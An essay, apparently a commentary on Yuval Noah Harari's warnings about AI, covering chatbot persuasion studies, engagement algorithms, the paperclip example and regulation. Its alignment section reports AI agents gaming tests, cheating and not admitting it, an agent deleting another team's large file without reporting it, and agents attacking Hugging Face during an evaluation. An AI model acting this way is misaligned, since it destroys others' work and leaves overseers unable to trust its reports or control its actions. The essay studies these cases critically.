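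In *Nexus*, Harari uses the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. Google fired him after he made his views public. Harari argues that a program that can lead someone to risk his job might also influence how he votes. Lemoine is a single, unusual case, but chatbots have become much more convincing since 2022.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

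Reason's reviewer doubts that people are so easy to influence. The reviewer points out that the QAnon conspiracy theory has convinced only some of the people already inclined to believe such things. The reviewer thinks Harari is wrong to conclude from it that almost everyone will fall for what an AI invents.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to each side. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

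Averaged across conditions, the conversation moved people's opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Opinions are easier to change than Reason suggests, at least among people who agree to have the conversation.

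Personalization added little to the models' persuasiveness, however. Giving them a participant's earlier answers or personal details, or training them on such information, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to a person's moral values. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. The greater the number of checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it tended to be.

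Many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, since telling another model to make things up had no significant effect on its persuasiveness. More likely, a model that produces 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of true ones. This fits Harari's view that people can be overwhelmed by junk information better than it fits his view that intimacy is what persuades them.

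Hackenburg and colleagues also made small models more persuasive. They trained a second program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and sent the participant only that reply. An engagement algorithm chooses posts in a similar way, but it predicts clicks. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so anyone with modest resources could build one. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

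The participants were being paid, and few people would choose to spend an evening hearing a chatbot list facts about rail policy. Harari may have a point that the experiment couldn't test, since intimacy might matter more for getting people to hear an argument than for making the argument stronger. Participants spent nine minutes with a stranger, which is too little time to form a friendship. Someone who already talks to a chatbot every night doesn't need to be paid to keep listening.

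OpenAI and MIT ran a trial that offers some evidence about how such attachments form. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

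People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw other people less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started. This is consistent with Harari's warning, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how ChatGPT affected the average person.

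The randomised comparisons in Fang and colleagues' study are less alarming. For the same amount of time spent, people with the expressive voice became slightly less dependent than those who typed, though heavy use tended to cancel such advantages. Personal conversations made people a little lonelier than open-ended ones but also less dependent. Neither result suggests that a warm voice and personal conversation are enough to create a strong attachment in a month. However, participants hadn't gone looking for a companion, and on average they spent little more than the required five minutes a day. A better test of Harari's idea would follow people who had sought out a companion and measure whether a chatbot they were fond of could change their politics.

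### Fake video and trust in institutions

Harari expects people to stop treating video as proof if anyone can make a convincing video of a president saying anything. He doesn't think this has to be a disaster. People have known for centuries that anyone can write a lie, so they judge a written report partly by who published it. They could do the same with video, and believe it if a newspaper or broadcaster they trust has checked it.

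Harari wants people to believe a video if they trust the institution that published it. This solution has a weakness, because political parties are institutions too, and a voter who trusts her party more than the newspapers will believe its fake video. Engagement algorithms may also make users less likely to see posts from the institutions best able to check a video. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm pushed posts from traditional media down people's feeds.

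### The 2024 election

Harari regards elections as the most important self-correcting mechanism in a democracy. Voters give someone power for a few years and can try someone else if that turns out to be a mistake. This works only if the people in office are willing to leave. Harari was concerned about Trump because Trump had not accepted his defeat in 2020 and had tried to overturn it.

Trump won in November 2024, Harris conceded the next day, and he took office in January 2025 without the violence of four years earlier. Because he won, the election did not show whether he would have accepted another defeat. Critics say he has since weakened the courts, the press and the independence of prosecutors, which are supposed to catch a president's mistakes. His supporters say he is doing what he promised voters, and that the prosecutions of Trump before the election were the real abuse of power.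 Courts have blocked some of his measures and allowed others, and Americans voted again in the November 2026 midterms.

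## Wrongly set goals and the remedies Harari proposes

Between 01:16:37 and 01:22:40, Harari explains the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of giving an AI system a goal whose pursuit matches what people want. A system with the wrong goal could do enormous harm that nobody intended. In his example, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine needs metal, energy and land that people are using for other things. People might also switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. So it kills them and turns the Earth, and eventually other planets, into paperclip factories.

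Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the example famous, but he had already used it in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, before Facebook or anything like ChatGPT existed. He was imagining a machine with one fixed goal.

Harari then gives social media as a small-scale example that has already happened. Companies set engagement as the goal and unintentionally produced anger and fear too, just as the factory owner hadn't intended to end the world.

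### Why companies choose goals they can count

An engagement algorithm has to score and rank a large number of posts as soon as someone opens the app. Clicks can be counted within seconds, but no one is checking whether a post helped someone understand the national budget, and finding out might take a year. Managers also like countable goals because they can set a target and see whether their staff have met it. In 2012 YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

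Facebook's weighting of the angry-face emoji is an example of a wrongly set goal. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in The Washington Post in 2021 that in 2017 Facebook's algorithm had begun counting each emoji reaction as five likes. Facebook's researchers later found that posts with many angry faces were more likely to contain misinformation. The company lowered the value of an angry face, then set it to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less violent content, and were as active as before.

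This fits Harari's account well, but the repair was ordinary. Some employees noticed a problem, argued with their colleagues for three years and changed a number. Facebook's algorithm had no means of stopping them, as Bostrom's machine would have tried to do.

It is also generous to call Facebook's goal of increasing engagement "wrongly set", since it made the company a lot of money. Engagement sells advertising, so the algorithm served shareholders well even where it served users badly. Killian Fox, who reviewed *Nexus* for The Guardian, noticed that the book hardly mentions capitalism. This is a serious omission because a company needs a reason to give up a profitable goal, even if its engineers are able to correct it.

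### From an amoeba to a Tyrannosaurus

Harari compares the AI that people have encountered so far to an amoeba. Evolution took billions of years to get from single cells to dinosaurs, but he expects AI to develop far faster. He asks what an AI Tyrannosaurus would do if an amoeba could cause this much trouble. The comparison holds only if badly chosen goals become more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that depends partly on how companies train the systems.

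Part of the problem does carry over to language models, because a program also grades them during their trial-and-error training. If a model is supposed to repair software, for example, the grader may run a set of tests, and training makes whatever the model did before passing them more likely. A model that passes by tampering with the tests gets the same reward as one that repairs the software. OpenAI warns that a model may learn in this way to pursue what its grader rewards, regardless of what its designers intended. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models learned to exploit the flaws in all four training set-ups tested, though no one had told them to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July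 seemed to do so mainly to learn how their test was scored.

But Bostrom's literal-minded machine is a poor picture of today's AI. Unlike Facebook's algorithm, which had no concept of anger, a language model is trained on human writing and can explain why the factory owner wouldn't want to die for paperclips. Companies build on this by having people rate the model's answers and by writing down how it should behave. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes training models to understand such a document before training them to follow it.

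However, a model that can identify what people want won't necessarily do it. The Decoder reports on an experiment in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried to correct a model that had learned to cheat. Training with human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks. Anthropic had more success by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed there. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led it to misbehave in other ways. This method wouldn't work on an engagement algorithm, which can't be told what is allowed.

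The security company Gray Swan has measured how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, testing 20 models in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal also describes what amounts to a very small-scale version of the paperclip story, in which an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

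GPT-6.2 Astra, a highly capable model, has the best score in this table, so cheating does not simply increase with ability. The companies' choices evidently matter a great deal. Astra's low figure may still understate its cheating, because a capable model could be better at recognising a test or hiding what it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. NIST, the US standards agency, also thinks cheating could become a bigger problem as models get better at finding new ways to do it.

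Harari was still making a version of the amoeba argument in October 2026. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he says that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. But people decide what AI systems learn and which ones to release, an advantage chickens never had over humans. The results above suggest that people have used this advantage with mixed success.

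### Would a responsible company lose?

Bartlett objects that if a platform stopped promoting outrage, it would lose its users to a more ruthless one. Harari replies that regulation can hold every company to the same rules, and that customers can demand something better.

The first half of this answer is much stronger. Someone who is tired of TikTok may stay because her friends are there. In a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to be off it. Many of them were using a product they wished did not exist, yet a company looking at its user numbers would see healthy demand.

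Bartlett may also overestimate how much companies earn from outrage. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped promoting posts for drawing angry-face reactions, and the experiment that removed hostile posts from X found no measurable loss either. His objection is stronger for companies racing to build more powerful AI, which could lose the market by slowing down. Anthropic says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", which implies that it doesn't want to slow down alone.

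In *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, a review of *Nexus* for The Atlantic, Immerwahr (2024) asks whether Harari's alarming warning helps anyone avoid the dangers. A story about paperclips doesn't help much, but Harari's proposals to Bartlett are more specific, and governments have tried several of them.

### Liability for what algorithms recommend

Harari would hold a company responsible for what its algorithm promotes, but not for everything its users write. He thinks a platform that pushes a false story to millions of people, like a newspaper editor who puts one on the front page, can't escape blame by pointing out that someone else wrote it.

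He applies this to the UK riots of summer 2024. After a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, a false rumour spread that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. Users invented and repeated the rumour, but X also displayed a false name for the killer among its trending topics, and TikTok suggested it as a search. British courts jailed some of those who had posted incitement, but the platforms faced no penalty.

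The main difficulty is that platforms rank nearly everything, so a company liable for whatever it ranks highly may bury any post that could lead to a lawsuit, including true accusations against powerful people. Bartlett's question about who would decide what is false also needs an answer. Courts already decide this in libel cases, but they take months, which is too slow to stop a riot that happens in an evening. Many falsehoods are also legal.

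American courts disagree about Harari's distinction. A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. On 27 August 2024, nine days before the episode came out, a federal appeals court ruled that it did not protect TikTok from a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl. She died after TikTok's algorithm showed her videos of people choking themselves until they fainted. The court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech, which is very close to Harari's view. In February 2025, in a case about the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, another appeals court held that arranging posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 protected Facebook. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

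The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that their services, including their algorithms, spread illegal content. These duties took effect in March 2025, after the riots. That year, a parliamentary committee concluded that the Act would have made little difference even if fully in force, because so much of the misleading material was legal.

California is now testing a similar principle on AI agents. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, calling the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). States have made public nuisance claims against makers of opioids and lead paint. Attorney General Rob Bonta considers the attack a predictable result of how OpenAI works and counts 80 known incidents. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading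 and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. The court has not yet ruled, but the lawsuit shows that calling AI an agent need not excuse its maker.

### Bots that pose as people

Harari wants to ban bots that pretend to be human. He doesn't object to a chatbot that gives medical advice, as long as people know they are talking to a chatbot. He has compared fake people to fake money, which governments ban because nobody could trust banknotes if forgeries were common.

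This proposal has made the most progress in law. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

Catching offenders is much harder. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum over four months, some under false identities such as that of a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators found out in 2025 because the researchers told them. A foreign intelligence service wouldn't disclose its bots, so the law will probably work much better on customer-service chatbots than on the bots that worry Harari most.

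### Proof of being human

Platforms could instead ask users to prove that they are human, but Bartlett worries that this would end anonymity. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity, and so may someone who wants to ask about an illness without her employer finding out. Harari proposes requiring proof only from accounts with large followings, which would exempt most people.

But it would also leave most bots alone, because the thousands of bots that make a story look popular don't need large followings. Verifying that an account's owner is human also doesn't show that the owner is honest. When X began showing where accounts were based in November 2025, several popular accounts that had presented themselves as patriotic Americans turned out to be in other countries, though their owners would presumably have passed a test for being human.

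The law is weak here. The Online Safety Act provides for the largest British platforms to offer adults a way to verify their identity, but users don't have to accept. A badge can also mislead people if the platform doesn't check who is behind it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its "verified" badge with little checking. An outside service could confirm that someone is human without telling the platform who they are. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises, but several European regulators have objected to how it handles the data.

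### Safety checks before release

Harari also wants companies to check that AI systems are safe before releasing them, as drug companies must with medicines. But a drug stays the same after its trial, while people find new uses for a language model every day. Anthropic says identifying the most worrying behaviour before release "remains challenging". The tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when a rule that applied only at release would not yet have taken effect.

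The EU requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Neither makes AI companies wait for a licence the way drug companies must.

In December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. This is a real step towards what Harari asked for, but the agreement is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.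 The companies will also hire their own auditors, as Enron did, and Enron's auditor approved its accounts until shortly before the company collapsed.

### Trusted institutions

Several of these remedies need an auditor, a court or some other body that the public trusts. This is another reason for Harari's emphasis on self-correcting institutions, but no law can make people trust them. When an honest newspaper publishes corrections, its enemies can quote them as proof that it is unreliable, an attack that a website can avoid by never admitting an error.

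Practice has mostly moved the other way since the interview. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Later that year Gallup found that 28 per cent of Americans trusted newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, the lowest figure it had recorded. Some of that distrust may be deserved, so institutions will have to improve as well as ask for more trust.

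### Cooperation between rivals

All of this is harder if countries and companies are afraid of falling behind. Harari's last remedy is for humans to cooperate. He later made his position more specific at the London event reported by The Nerve, where he said he was not asking for AI development to stop. He wants people to use existing AI in areas such as medicine and transport, and not to race to superintelligence.

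That line is difficult to draw, because a model that helps chemists design drugs can also help engineers build the next model. The December agreement doesn't draw it, and all six companies in it are American, so it can't reassure anyone worried about China. A treaty would need a way to detect violations. Countries can check a ban on nuclear tests because seismographs detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a data centre used to train a more powerful model looks, from outside, much like one used to answer emails.
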